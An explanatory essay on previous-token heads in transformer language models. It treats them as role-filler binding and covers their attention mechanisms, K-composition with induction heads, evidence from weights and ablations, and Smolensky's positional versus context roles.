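# Previous-token information in transformers as role-filler binding

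## What is role-filler binding, and what is a previous-token head?

Role-filler binding is the representation of which item occupies which place in a structure, such as who loves and who is loved in "Pat loves Jody". Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied for decades whether and how neural networks can do this. A previous-token head is a small part of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It copies information about each piece of a text into the network's record for the next piece. In "the cat sat on the mat", the record for "mat" then holds something like "the word before this one was *the*". This looks much like role-filler binding, with "the" as the item and "previous word" as the place it occupies.

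### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents the sequence 2, 1, 7 by adding together the vectors (lists of numbers) for "2", "1" and "7". Addition ignores order, so 2, 7, 1 produces the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call such a code a "bag-of-numbers". A network with only this code could not reverse a sequence. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to reverse sequences, and the networks reached perfect accuracy, so their internal vectors must also have held information about order.

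Sentences raise the same difficulty. "Pat loves Jody" and "Jody loves Pat" contain the same three words, and Huyck uses the pair in *Variable Binding by Synaptic Strength Change* to show that a sentence's meaning is more than the sum of its parts. The standard example in vision is a scene with two objects. If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple beside a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call this by its neuroscience name, the "superposition catastrophe", and trace a simple form of it to Rosenblatt in 1961.

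An obvious remedy is to give every combination its own unit or vector, but this requires a lot of storage. Huyck points out that two sets of 100 features would require 10,000 stored pairs, and that the number grows exponentially as more kinds of feature are added. Zhang and McCoy add that even with unlimited storage, such a code would leave out how the combinations are related. "1 in second place" and "1 in third place" would be separate items, with nothing to mark that both involve a 1.

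Greff and colleagues argued that neural networks fail to generalise as people do because of the binding problem. In their account, training fixes the routes along which information flows in an ordinary network, so the network cannot regroup information for each new input. But current language models have no trouble with the Pat and Jody example, so they must have some way of recording who did what to whom, and researchers can now look for it inside the models.

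### Roles, fillers and bindings

A **role** is a slot in a structure, such as "first item" or "agent" (the one who acts). A **filler** is the item that occupies the role in a particular case. **Binding** them means representing that this filler occupies this role, in a form that later processing can use. **Unbinding** recovers the filler from the bound representation given the role, or the role given the filler. For the sequence 2, 1, 7, the roles are first, second and third place, and the bindings are the pairs (2, first), (1, second) and (7, third). Unbinding with the role "second" returns 1.

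Much of the older literature uses "variable" for role and "value" for filler. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) quotes a definition by Marcus and colleagues, in which variable binding is a "transitory or permanent" link between a variable and an arbitrary instance of it. The variable might be the X of algebra or the subject of a sentence. It matters that the instance is arbitrary. Huyck gives the example of a rule that if X gave Y to Z, then Z possesses Y. The rule is useful only if X, Y and Z can take any names, including names that have never been in those places before.

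The phrase "transitory or permanent" covers two kinds of binding that other writers distinguish. In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, Hummel and Heaton (2025) call a binding *dynamic* if the system can create and destroy it on the fly and if binding does not change the representations of the role and filler. The same neurons must represent the lion in "the lion is larger than the monkey" and "the lion preys on the monkey", and the same neurons must represent "larger" when the comparison is between $2,000 and $1,000. A *static* binding is a unit dedicated to one particular conjunction. Hummel and Heaton hold that brains need static bindings for long-term memory, but that static bindings alone do not make a symbol system. Huyck uses "variable binding" only for pairings that a system can erase, so that red can be bound to a square and then to a triangle.

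In an artificial network, this division roughly corresponds to the one between weights and activations. Weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterward, while activations are numbers the network computes anew for each input. A language model can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in its weights. If Pat loves Jody in a story that is new to the model, it has to represent that fact in its activations while it processes the story.

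One old way to make such temporary pairings is to reserve a place for each role. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, uses the example of NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a window of seven letters, with a separate pool of units for each position. Each pool represented a role, and the active unit in it represented the filler. Smolensky compared these pools to computer registers. He thought them hardly natural or desirable in a neural network because they let fillers be patterns spread over many units but kept roles as locations, and he wanted roles to be patterns too.

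### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A transformer also begins with something like registers. It splits a text into **tokens**, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Each token has a numbered **position** in the text, and the network keeps one vector at each position. Greff and colleagues therefore count the transformer's attention mechanism among the methods that give each object its own slot.

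The vector at a position is called the **residual stream**. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned in training, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another by reading from it and adding to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Different components can thus store information in different subspaces of the same vector, where it stays until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues preferred the name "residual stream" to the usual "embedding" partly because they believed that the vector at a position often uses some of its space for information about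 other tokens.

Such information can get there only through attention. The other main component of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. An **attention head** moves information from one position to another. For each position *i* it assigns a weight to every position *j* up to and including *i*, and the weights add up to 1. It "attends" to the positions that get large weights. Two matrices govern what happens:

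- The **QK matrix** decides where the head attends. It gives each pair of positions a score, xᵢᵀ · QK · xⱼ, where x is the residual stream at a position. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into the weights Aᵢⱼ. In the usual terms, position *i* supplies a query, position *j* supplies a key, and the score measures how well they match.
- The **OV matrix** decides what the head copies from there. The head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ, which goes into the residual stream at *i*.

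To show that the two jobs are separable, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one runs a model made only of attention heads, records all the attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. The second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the OV matrices alone determine what each head copies from the positions it attends to.

The QK and OV matrices are fixed after training, but the attention weights depend on the text, so attention provides some of the flexible routing that Greff and colleagues found missing from ordinary networks. A previous-token head uses very little of this flexibility, because it attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text.

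### From the previous token to the next

A **previous-token head** attends mainly to the position just before the current one and copies information from it. The vector it adds at the current position is the **previous-token write**. The head attends to the same relative position for nearly every token in every text, but the information it copies varies. Some heads attend to the preceding position more exclusively than others. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the relevant head also gave some weight to the current token and the one two places back. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) found two heads in a 127-million-parameter model that placed 99 and 96 per cent of their attention on the preceding position.

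The best-understood use of the write is in completing repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, B is a good guess for what comes next. For example, after an unusual surname that the tokeniser splits in two has appeared once, its first half predicts its second. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The head that carries it out is called an **induction head**, and it sits in a later layer than the previous-token head it depends on.

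Fittschen and colleagues trace the steps on the sequence "a b c a b", which should continue with c. First, the previous-token head copies each token's identity one position forward, so the position of c now carries both c and "preceded by b". Then, at the final b, the induction head forms a query from that token and compares it with keys formed from what the previous-token head wrote. The query matches the key at the position of c, so the head attends there, and its OV matrix copies c to the output, which raises the probability of c as the next token.

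One layer would not be enough to predict B after the second A in the pattern A, B, …, A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B's position and the second A initially have no information in common. A head that matched identical tokens would attend to the first A and copy A instead of B. A previous-token head fixes this by writing information about A at B's position, so that a later head can match the second A to that position and copy B. Elhage and colleagues call this **K-composition**, in which a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote.

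Fittschen and colleagues demonstrated this dependence by feeding their model sequences of random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. They measured how much attention an induction head paid, from each token in the repeat, to the token that had followed it the first time. One head scored 0.70. When they set the output of both previous-token heads to zero, its score fell to 0.01, about chance level. Removing a head's entire output doesn't show which part of it mattered, but they also wrote a version of the circuit by hand into an untrained network. Its previous-token heads passed on the identity of the preceding token, and its induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training.

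Random tokens are a hard test because knowing which words tend to follow which doesn't help predict them. Olsson and colleagues conclude that the rule holds regardless of what A and B are, and that induction heads largely decouple the two, though they add that some heads may still specialise in certain kinds of token. The mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models but keeps its core principle, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

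### A binding, or one more feature?

In terms of binding, "the token before this one" is a role, b is its filler, the previous-token head binds them, and the induction head uses the pairing. The pairing is temporary because it exists only in the activations for one text and does not change the weights.

However, previous-token information can be described more simply in terms of *features*, a term used by researchers who study the insides of language models. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activations, often a direction, that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal influence on it. The concept can be any distinct and reusable unit of information, and "preceded by b" seems to qualify. On this description, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has up to 50,000 "preceded by" features in its residual stream, alongside features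 for plural nouns or French text, and the idea of a role adds nothing.

Zhang and McCoy compare the two descriptions, which make different claims about the network. If a vector is just a sum of concepts, each concept can have any direction, and the direction for "preceded by b" need not be related to the directions for "preceded by d" or plain "b". If the vector is a sum of bindings, a single operation builds each term from a representation of the filler and a representation of the role, so the terms must share some structure. The success of induction on random tokens is evidence for some regularity of this kind, since the network would have to learn a list of 50,000 unrelated entries one by one.

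The phrase "preceded by b" has one part that names a relation and another that names a token, but this does not show that the vector it describes has anything corresponding to each. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn warned against inferring a network's structure from the labels people give its parts. A node labelled "A&B" does not contain a node for A, and the network would run the same under any other label. To find out whether the vector has this structure, we have to examine the matrices and experiment on them.

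The head's simplicity is another reason to doubt that it performs role-filler binding. It serves only one role, and a role that never varies is hard to distinguish from no role at all. Hummel and Heaton make a similar point about reaching for a glass. The distance between glass and hand is formally a relation between two things, but if the second is always the hand, the brain can manage with a simple property of the glass, "hand-distance". "The token before this one was b" might likewise reduce to a property of the current position.

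Three comparisons can help decide whether previous-token information counts as role-filler binding. The first is with Smolensky's tensor products, which give an exact formula for a binding. The second is with binding by synchrony, in which the units for a role and its filler are active at the same time. The third is with the requirements that Fodor, Pylyshyn and other defenders of classical symbolic architecture set for counting a system as having structured representations.

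## How does the head find the previous token, and what does it write?

A head's QK and OV matrices are fixed, so we can calculate what a previous-token head should add to the residual stream and how an induction head should read it, and then look for both in trained models.

### Finding the position

To attend to the previous token whatever it is, a head needs attention scores that depend only on position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives a simple way to produce them. If the vector at each position j includes the numbers j and j², the QK matrix can produce the score 2(i − 1)j − j² between the current position i and each position j. This score is highest when j is i − 1. At position 5, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. Position 4 has the highest score by only one point, so softmax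 gives it just 57 per cent of the attention. Multiplying the QK matrix by eight widens the margin to eight points and raises that share to 99.9 per cent.

Trained models find the previous token less neatly. GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, which it adds to the token's embedding. These vectors form a helix along their three main directions of variation, so a head could in principle use them to look up the position one step back. But giving each group of ten neighbouring positions the average of their vectors hardly changes the model's output or the attention of its main previous-token heads, so those heads must get the exact order from somewhere else.

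The causal mask gives the model information about position by letting each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over all the positions they can attend to. Each position can attend to one more token than the position before it, so the outputs of these heads vary with position. An early previous-token head uses this information to give higher scores to tokens nearer the end of the text, with a penalty for any token that matches the current one. The mask excludes later positions and the penalty rules out the current one, so the previous token gets the highest score.

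This method is imprecise. In one head that uses it, the second most favoured distance gets a third as much attention as the previous token. A sharper head, L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), combines the outputs of several of the early heads, and its second most favoured distance gets only about a hundredth as much attention as the previous token. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disturbs L4H11's attention even when the position vectors are intact, so L4H11 depends on the layers below it.

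Many later models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, instead use **rotary position encodings**, which add no position vector to the residual stream. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the match between a query and a key only through the distance between them. Each pair rotates at its own speed. The fastest rotates by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest, in the standard setting, by roughly a ten-thousandth of that.

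*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a previous-token head from these rotations. Before rotation, every position has the same key, and every query is that key turned back by one step. After rotation, each query lines up exactly with the key one position behind it. At n positions from the previous token, a pair of dimensions that turns by g radians per token contributes in proportion to cos(gn). For the fastest pair, this cosine is 1 at the previous token and 0.54 one position to either side. For the slowest, it is almost exactly 1 at every nearby position, so that pair can't distinguish neighbours.

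The fastest pair alone is not enough to single out the previous token, because its rotation repeats. After 44 tokens it has made almost exactly seven full turns, and its contribution is back to 0.9998. But in a head with 256 dimensions, the size Gemma 7B uses, the next pair turns by about 0.93 radians per token and contributes −0.99 at that distance, so the two nearly cancel. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed maximum length of text, such a head can put as close to all of its attention on the previous token as desired.

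Gemma 7B appears to have learned something very close to this construction. Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in its first layer that relies on the highest frequencies, which most of the model's heads use much less than the lowest. They report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B. They also prove that a head without position encoding cannot work as a previous-token head. If the context is one token repeated, all the keys are identical, so the head attends to every position equally. GPT-2 small avoids this problem because the vectors at different positions already differ when they reach its previous-token heads.

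Elhage and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that their small models could use a similar rotation. Those models added sinusoidal position vectors to the queries and keys. Shifting such a vector by one position rotates it, and a QK matrix can learn that rotation.

Some heads attend to the previous token only when it is a particular token. Barbero and colleagues describe a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as in "I'm", and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The head uses high frequencies to check the position and appears to use low ones for content. An apostrophe is the only previous token its output can record.

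### What the head adds to the stream

Once the head has its attention weights, the rest is linear. The residual stream at position t changes from xₜ to

xₜ + Σⱼ Aₜⱼ · OV · xⱼ

and if nearly all the attention falls on the previous position, this is close to

xₜ + OV · xₜ₋₁.

The second term is what the head writes about the previous token. It is that token's vector multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every token and position. The next sections discuss which part of this expression represents a role and whether the whole expression is a tensor product.

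The multiplication by OV matters because it can preserve the order of the two tokens. If OV left vectors unchanged, the stream would hold the plain sum xₜ + xₜ₋₁, and "dog bites" would produce the same vector at its second token as "bites dog", which is the bag-of-numbers problem again with two tokens. When OV transforms the copy, the first phrase gives "bites" plus a transformed "dog", and the second gives "dog" plus a transformed "bites". These sums differ as long as OV moves the copy away from the directions that represent the current token.

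OV also compresses the vector, because it is the product of two smaller matrices. One reduces the vector to the size of the head, and the other expands it again. Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a stream of 768, so a single head could write into at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens cannot have 50,000 mutually perpendicular copies in that space, but the number of *almost* perpendicular vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, as Yang and colleagues point out. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/8 in size, so the code for "preceded by *dog*" will overlap a little with the codes for many other tokens. A later head can still pick out the right one, because a copy matches itself with a cosine of 1.

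What the head writes depends on what xₜ₋₁ contains. In the first layer of a model with rotary encodings, xₜ₋₁ is only the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small it also includes the position vector, so the head may copy some information about position too. In later layers it includes whatever earlier heads and MLPs have added, possibly the word's grammatical number or the topic of the passage. OV determines which of this information the head writes. Elhage and colleagues, looking at models slightly larger than the ones they analysed in detail, saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. Saying that the head writes "the identity of the previous token" is therefore a simplification, and it is most accurate for early layers.

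Softmax also never gives a position exactly zero weight, so the write includes a little of every earlier token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) analyses an idealised two-layer transformer in which the first head's score is 1 for the previous position and 0 for every other. The weight on the previous token at position t is then e/(t + e − 1), where e is about 2.718. That is 58 per cent at position 3 but less than 3 per cent at position 100, where the write would be mostly a mix of the other 99 tokens. If the previous position's score were 8 instead of 1, the previous token would get 97 per cent even at position 100. The write is a clean copy only if the head puts nearly all its weight on the previous token, as the sharpest heads in GPT-2 small and Gemma do.

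### How the induction head reads it

An induction head at position t compares its own stream with the stream at each earlier position s. Suppose the current token is a, the token at s is c, and the token before s is b. If u(a) stands for the embedding of a, and likewise for the others, the stream at s is u(c) + OV · u(b). The attention score then includes the term

u(a)ᵀ · QK · OV · u(b)

where QK belongs to the induction head and OV to the previous-token head. This is K-composition written out. If the product QK · OV makes the term large when a and b are the same token and small otherwise, the head will attend to positions whose predecessor matches the current token.

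The full score also has other terms, such as u(a)ᵀ · QK · u(c), which compares the two current tokens. The induction head has to keep this term small, or it would attend to the earlier copy of a itself.

This small example is based on the induction circuit that Yang and colleagues built by hand, which stacks a code for the current token on top of a code for the previous one. The vocabulary has three tokens, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and the residual stream has six coordinates. The first three hold the current token, and the last three start at zero. The previous-token head's OV matrix copies the first three coordinates of the preceding position into the last three coordinates of the current one. Given the context A B C A, the task is to predict what follows the second A.

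The induction head compares the *current* coordinates at position 4 with the *previous* coordinates at every position, and its QK matrix gives each match a score of 8.

| Position | Token | Current coordinates | Previous coordinates | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 0.9990 |
| 3 | C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
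| 4 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The attention weights come from softmax. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 and e⁰ is 1, position 2 gets 2,981/2,984 of the attention. The induction head's OV matrix copies the current coordinates of the positions it attends to into the prediction. This gives B a weight of 0.9990, A about 0.0007 (from positions 1 and 4 together) and C about 0.0003, so the model predicts B.

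If the previous-token head adds the previous token's vector without changing coordinates, the four streams become (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). If the induction head then compares whole vectors, the last one scores 1 with each of the first three and 2 with itself, so the head attends to its own position and predicts A. The sums include the previous tokens but don't mark which token is current and which came before.

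The score of 8 is enough here because the context is short. In a context of 1,000 tokens with a single match, it would give the matching position only 75 per cent of the attention, while a score of 12 would give it 99 per cent. Depth also matters. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that a one-layer transformer can perform induction only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Separate blocks of coordinates make the example easy to read, but a trained model doesn't have such blocks. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The "previous coordinates" of a real model are therefore a subspace at an arbitrary angle to the coordinate axes, so looking at individual coordinates will not reveal it.

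The induction head must also know how each token looks after OV has transformed it. Bietti and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe this kind of knowledge as an associative memory, which stores pairs and returns one member when given the other. A matrix can store pairs of vectors as a sum of products p · rᵀ, one for each pair. When the matrix multiplies one of the r vectors, it returns the matching p, as long as the r vectors are nearly perpendicular. For induction, the pairs consist of each token's embedding and its transformed copy:

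QK = Σ u(b) · (OV · u(b))ᵀ, summed over the tokens b.

On this account, the OV circuit could scramble the embeddings at random, and the induction head could still learn which scrambled vector belongs to which token.

However, a memory of pairs may cover only some tokens. Bietti and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which most tokens followed fixed statistics. A few "trigger" tokens each had the same successor throughout a sequence, but that successor changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find it in the context. When the triggers stayed the same throughout training, the induction head became active only for those tokens, but when they varied between sequences, it became active for every repeated token. The same architecture can therefore learn a short list of special cases or a general rule, depending on its training data. Only the general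 rule would meet the requirement that a variable can take any value.

### Evidence from the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for this circuit in the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. They gave each pair of heads a composition score, which measures how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes. For K-composition it is

‖QK · OV‖ / (‖QK‖ · ‖OV‖)

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected from random matrices of the same shape. In the published figure, only one first-layer head had significant scores, and only for K-composition. It was the previous-token head, and the heads that read from it were the induction heads.

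The software behind that figure was later found to have a bug. It multiplied the matrices in a different order, a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The corrected figure still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but the model turned out to be less simple than first thought. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the previous-token write was an important part of what they used, but not all of it.

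A composition score shows that one head reads from another, but not how the reading head uses the information. To find that out, Elhage and colleagues multiplied together the matrices along the whole path from token to token. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for tokens a and b gives the effect of current token a on attention to positions preceded by b. If the head attends to positions preceded by the current token, the diagonal should be strongly positive.

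Elhage and colleagues summarised the table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens raises attention to positions preceded by members of the same group. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the tables for the induction heads were extremely biased towards positive ones. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so this is good evidence of matching on average. However, they acknowledge that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still fail to match some tokens.

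They also considered whether the test was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their high K-composition. They answered that a score can be large without being positive. The bug slightly weakens this answer. The mistaken formula measured how far an induction head's query draws on the subspace into which the previous-token head moves data, so it already favoured heads that were set up for matching. But a norm ignores signs, so the positive signs remain a separate finding.

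The model's behaviour agreed with its weights. When Elhage and colleagues gave it the same random sequence of tokens three times in a row, the induction heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, propose the "common bridge representation hypothesis", which says that earlier heads write to a shared subspace from which later heads read. They measured how well the subspaces matched in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial task. In large language models, they compared previous-token heads with induction heads and tested the link through shuffling and projection. If the hypothesis is right, the subspace acts like a common slot that any of several earlier heads can fill and any of several later heads can read.

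### What happens without the write

Since 2025, researchers have tested previous-token heads mostly by removing them from much larger models. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and a task with 16 words arranged on a four-by-four grid. The model received only a random walk of 1,400 words ("apple bird milk sand..."), in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid, and had to predict a valid next word. After about 1,000 words, it gave roughly 90 per cent of its probability to valid neighbours.

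Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by their attention to the preceding position and set the output of the top ones to zero. Removing the top two cut accuracy to below 60 per cent, and removing the top 32 cut it to about 30 per cent. Random guessing among the 16 words would score 18.8 per cent. When he removed random heads from outside the top groups, accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent.

Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered accuracy to about 40 per cent, but accuracy kept rising as the text went on. Removing the top previous-token heads instead made it level off. K-composition would explain the difference, because the weaker induction heads that remain can still use each new example, but only if previous-token heads have written the information they match against.

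Arditi also plotted the vectors at individual positions late in the walk. Vectors for the same word formed separate clusters according to the word before it, and those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the two words' centres. So a single vector carried information about both the current and previous tokens, as the formula for the write predicts. He suggested that this mixing explains why the model's average vectors for the 16 words form a map of the grid, a result Park and colleagues reported in 2025. In a simulation, he gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the same map appeared. The simulation left out OV. Arditi notes that OV in a single head has too low a rank to pass a vector through unchanged.

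Arditi concluded that the map is a by-product of induction. A replication by jackransome, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, suggests this is only partly right. Deleting the three dimensions that held most of the map reduced accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while deleting three random dimensions made no difference. Removing 32 heads of the kind Arditi removed reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and doing both reduced it to 20 per cent, barely above chance. Other parts of the model may therefore use the mixture of neighbouring tokens in ways the simple induction circuit doesn't include.

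Evidence from other models is limited because the models tested were already poor at the task. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with about a billion active parameters, and tested them on random text in which a pair A B appeared once and A then appeared again. The intact models' accuracy at predicting B was only 4.05, 1.00 and 4.80 per cent. Removing the heads reduced it to zero in two models and to 0.3 per cent in the third.

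The control was also poor. In the third model, removing random heads lowered accuracy from 4.80 to 1.30 per cent. The control figures for all three models are identical to those in Xu's separate test of induction heads, which involved fewer heads and partly different layers, so they may not be proper controls for this test. In a further check on one of the models, removing one random set of heads *raised* accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent, so the task is a bad measure of what any particular head contributes.

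Xu's results for a smaller model, with 124 million parameters, are more informative. This model scored 16.1 per cent on the same task. Removing any one of its three main induction heads lowered the score by between 5 and 10 percentage points. Removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point, so those three are apparently replaceable. However, the test did not include the model's one previous-token head that is far more selective than the rest.

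Induction heads have substitutes too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better several models predict a block of random tokens the second time they see it. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of this improvement, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2-large, where many other heads compensated. A small effect from removing a few heads is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is unimportant.

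Changing which tokens are paired can test whether the pairing matters, which removing heads can't show. L4H11 in GPT-2 small allows such a test. When a prompt asks the model to repeat the phrase "ninja turtle pirate" and stops after the second "ninja", the model gives "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent. The test redirects L4H11's attention at the first "pirate" so that it copies from "ninja" instead of "turtle", and doubles the head's output. The residual stream at "pirate" then encodes "ninja" as the previous token, though the text is unchanged. The model now predicts "pirate" with a probability of 65 per cent, and "turtle" falls to 26 per cent. Its prediction follows the altered pairing instead of the actual word order, although this is a single prompt and doubling the output exaggerates the head's normal influence.

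## Which item is the role and which is the filler?

Redirecting L4H11's attention changed the vector at "pirate", and there are two ways to describe the change. In the first, the token before "pirate" changed from "turtle" to "ninja", so "ninja" is the filler of a role. In the second, "pirate" changed from the token right after "turtle" to the token right after "ninja", so "ninja" is part of the role and "pirate" is the filler.

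The same choice arises for any sequence A B. The residual stream at B holds u(B) + OV · u(A), the current token plus a transformed copy of the previous one. We can read this vector as containing two bindings, in which B fills the role "current token" and A fills the role "the token before me". We can call this the **positional reading**. On the **context reading**, the vector contains one binding, in which B fills the role "comes right after A".

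The context reading matches what an induction head does when A appears again. The head starts from the role "comes right after A" and recovers its filler, B.

The positional reading can also describe this step, but less directly. In that reading, the text is a table with one row for each position and two columns, "current" and "previous". The induction head finds the row with A in the "previous" column and returns the entry in the "current" column. In both readings, the previous-token head copies A as content, and the induction head then uses A as an address.

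Other components could use the same vector with position as the role and the token as the filler. To distinguish "ice cream" from "sour cream", a later layer at "cream" would use the role "previous token" to recover the filler, "ice" or "sour".

### Positional roles and context roles

Smolensky drew this distinction in 1990 for strings of letters. In a *positional* decomposition, the roles are places in the string, such as first or second. In a *context* decomposition, a letter's neighbours define its role. The b in "aba" fills the role "preceded by a and followed by a", and the first a fills the role "at the start of the string and followed by b".

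For a single string, positional roles are the safer choice, because context roles can fail when the same context occurs twice. But Smolensky showed that context roles can be safer when a network stores several strings at once by adding their representations. In his example, the network stores the pairs "ab" and "cd". Under positional roles, the sum records that a and c are in first place and that b and d are in second place. The pairs "ad" and "cb" produce the same sum, so the network can't tell which letters belonged together.

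Smolensky defines the context role in a pair by the letter that follows, so "ab" becomes a single binding of a to the role "followed by b". A previous-token head instead provides the preceding item as context.

| Roles | Bindings for ab and cd | Bindings for ad and cb |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the pair | a first, b second, c first, d second | a first, d second, c first, b second |
| Following letter (Smolensky's example) | a before b, c before d | a before d, c before b |
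| Preceding letter (previous-token head) | b after a, d after c | d after a, b after c |

The two cells in the top row contain the same four bindings in a different order. In each of the other rows, the two cells share no bindings.

A language model has to keep thousands of such pairs apart in a single text. It has an advantage over Smolensky's network because each pair has its own position, so the model does not have to add them all together. If they were added together, the vectors alone would not keep the pairs apart. For example, if a head attended equally to the positions of b and d, it would average u(b) + OV · u(a) with u(d) + OV · u(c), and the pairs "ad" and "cb" would give the same average. The induction head avoids this because it compares its query with each position's key separately before adding up what it copies.

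A well-known use of context roles before transformers was the neural network that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 to learn the past tense of English verbs. It represented each sound in a word together with its neighbours, using "Wickelfeatures", named after the psychologist Wickelgren, who had proposed a code of this kind in 1969. For "weed", the network represented w between the start of the word and the vowel, the vowel between w and d, and d between the vowel and the end of the word.

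Smolensky explains that this suited the task because the regular past-tense ending depends on the last sound of the verb, as in "weeded", "buzzed" (which ends in a d sound) and "bussed" (which ends in a t sound). It doesn't matter whether that sound is the third or the sixth in the word. Context roles directly represent which sound comes just before the end of the word. Induction is similar because it depends on what followed A, not on where A occurred in the text.

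### Which roles do trained networks use?

Researchers have compared how well the two kinds of role describe trained networks, and positional roles usually do better. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave seven language models lists of three to five nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness", and studied the vector at the full stop after each list. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the list from this vector. They then fitted tensor-product formulas with different kinds of role to the vector, and tested whether the decoder could reconstruct the list from each formula's output.

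When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the decoder did about as well as with the model's own vectors. When each word's role was the word before it, the decoder did much worse, even though this scheme had 301 roles and the positional scheme had only 12.

McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave strings of letters. Roles based on both neighbours always did worse than roles based on position counted from both ends, even though the first scheme had 729 roles and the second had 21. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) earlier made the same comparison for recurrent networks that memorised strings of digits.

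These results are good evidence that language models don't generally use context roles to summarise a list, but weak evidence about previous-token heads. The vector at the full stop has to represent the whole list, while a previous-token write concerns one pair of tokens. Commas also separated the nouns, so at "trouble", a previous-token head would have written "preceded by a comma", as it would at nearly every other noun, and nothing about "lion".

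### How a filler becomes an address

Smolensky's theory allows two ways for the same item to be a filler at one step and part of a role at the next.

Smolensky's formula for a binding, the tensor product, treats the role and the filler alike, so unbinding works the same way from either one. Any asymmetry comes from how the bindings in a structure combine. A role usually has only one filler at a time, but the same filler can occupy several roles, so unbinding from a filler may return a mixture of roles.

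By this standard, "the token before me" is the more typical role, because every position after the first has exactly one previous token. "Comes right after A" can have many fillers in one text, or none.

The second is that a value can also serve as a variable. Smolensky describes a network in which one group of units holds the value of one binding and also the variable of another. This is like a program looking up x, finding that it contains the name y, and then looking up y. The induction circuit has a similar chain. The previous-token head looks up the position one step back and finds A. The induction head then uses A to look up B.

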